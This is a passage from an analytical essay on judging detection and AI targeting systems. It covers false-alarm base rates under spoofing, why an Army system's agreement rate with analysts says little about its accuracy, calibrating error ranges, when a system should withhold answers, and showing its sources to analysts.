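In the calm area, five out of six alarms are wrong because there are 99 genuine tracks for every false one. Precision rises to 89% in the contested area, although the detector is no better. The unflagged tracks there, which the system treats as sound, are about 40 times as likely to be false as those in the calm area. An analyst who looks only at the alarms would therefore miss this and think the detector was working better.

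The last column is more realistic, because detection and false alarm rates seldom stay the same under attack. Interference scatters the reported positions of honest ships, so more of them cross the alarm threshold that the operator set in ordinary conditions. An opponent can also keep false tracks below the threshold or use a kind of attack that is new to the detector. Unfamiliar attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of several satellite-spoofing detectors. Alarms also rise from 590 to 3,900, so a team that could check every alarm in calm conditions may have time for fewer than one in six during an attack.

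Calm conditions can also lead operators to choose the wrong threshold. If five out of six alarms are wrong for months, operators have good reason to raise the threshold. This saves work every day but lowers the detection rate, which becomes apparent only when false tracks become common. Operators could keep a second, lower threshold for periods when other evidence suggests interference. The lower threshold would produce more false alarms, so they would also need more people to check the alarms, or a rule for checking the most consequential tracks first.

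### Agreement with analysts

The US Army has described a different test, agreement with human analysts, for an AI system it is developing to process targets. In February 2026, Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands one of its task forces in Europe, told reporters that a large war there might require the Army to process 1,500 targets a day, more than people could handle. According to Dagens, the system can link evidence such as shipping activity, power outages and deliveries to identify possible military preparations. Pickler said that people still check its work at several steps, and that the aim is for it to agree with a room of analysts on 90 to 95 of every 100 target sets (Wright, 2026, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*). He gave no figure for how often the system or the analysts were right.

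If the figure applies to individual targets, the system and the analysts would disagree on 75 to 150 of 1,500 targets a day. If they agree on 95% of cases, their accuracy can differ by at most five percentage points. When the analysts are right 80% of the time, the system must be right between 75% and 85% of the time. But if the analysts are right only half the time, the system could agree with them on 95% of cases and be right as little as 45% of the time.

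False data can lower both figures together. Suppose 20 of the 100 target sets are based on forged tracks, and neither the analysts nor the system notices. The two may still agree on all 100 and be wrong about 20. Adding analysts would not help if they all worked from the same data.

A high rate of agreement can also arise by chance. If the analysts and the system each label a random 95% of objects as harmless, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), which would meet the lower end of the Army's aim without any skill on either side. If half the objects were real targets and each side labelled a random half of all objects as targets, they would agree only 50% of the time. The agreement figure therefore means little unless the mix of cases in the test is known.

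Agreement is still useful for checking whether software reproduces work that analysts already do well, and disagreements show which cases to recheck. To measure accuracy, testers need cases whose answers they know from elsewhere. They can insert false tracks into realistic data and count how many the system and the analysts each accept. They can also give a separate group of analysts a source that the system did not use, such as recent satellite images. If that group reaches the same answer as the system, that is much stronger evidence.

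### When the system is unsure

A system that cannot resolve a conflict can still give a useful answer if it reports the conflict. It could do this by widening the error range. For the phone on the straight street, the stated error was about 5 m although the two readings were 100 m apart. The range should have been wide enough to include both. Reporting two possible positions would be better still, because a single bell curve centred halfway between the readings would make the midpoint the most likely position, although neither source put the phone there.

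An operator can use past results to check how wide the ranges should be. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 answers, each given with a 90% range, and finds that only 700 of the ranges contain the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 1.6 times as wide. This correction requires ground truth and applies only while conditions resemble those of the test, so ranges that were correct before an attack may be far too narrow during it.

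The system can also withhold its answer. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as no answer, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. At 90%, the expected harm of answering is 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as that of withholding. This rule works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated. If it reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, answering does three times as much harm on average as withholding.

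The harm caused by errors differs greatly between uses. Among people who received an earthquake alert and felt nothing, 79% still found it very helpful, according to Stogaitis. In the Marmara survey, however, such people were more likely than others to say they would trust the alerts less in future, so false alarms do some harm. Closing an airport for a drone that does not exist does far more harm, which justifies demanding stronger evidence first, but missing a real attack drone may lead to deaths.

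Google bases the urgency of its earthquake alerts on expected shaking, not on confidence in the estimate. *Android early earthquake warnings* now describes three levels, with "Be Ready" in the middle. More levels would not have helped much in Türkiye in 2023, because the estimated magnitude was so low that it corresponded to the weakest alert. A system could choose the level using the upper end of its range of plausible estimates instead of its best estimate. It would then miss fewer dangerous earthquakes but alarm more people unnecessarily.

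An operator who allows a system to withhold answers should publish how often it does so, because 99% accuracy on the answers it gives can mislead users if it answered only one case in ten. The display must also distinguish "no answer" from "nothing there", or a jammed area will look like an empty one. An opponent may settle for jamming the system until it stops answering, since this can be easier than making it give a particular false answer. Users therefore need another way to check when the system doesn't answer, such as a patrol, a phone call or a physical inspection.

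The system can also show its sources. The University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* describes a discussion in which one panellist stressed the importance of stating confidence levels and acknowledging gaps in intelligence. Wayne McCool, a former senior US intelligence official, thought AI could help with confidence levels if experts integrated it properly into their analysis. For a ship's position, a useful display would list the times of the last broadcast and the last satellite image, any source that disagreed and any sources with a common origin. An analyst who sees "95% confident, three sources" may approve a target. If the display also shows that all three sources repeat one AIS broadcast and that the last image is 14 hours old, the analyst has a reason to ask for a new image first.
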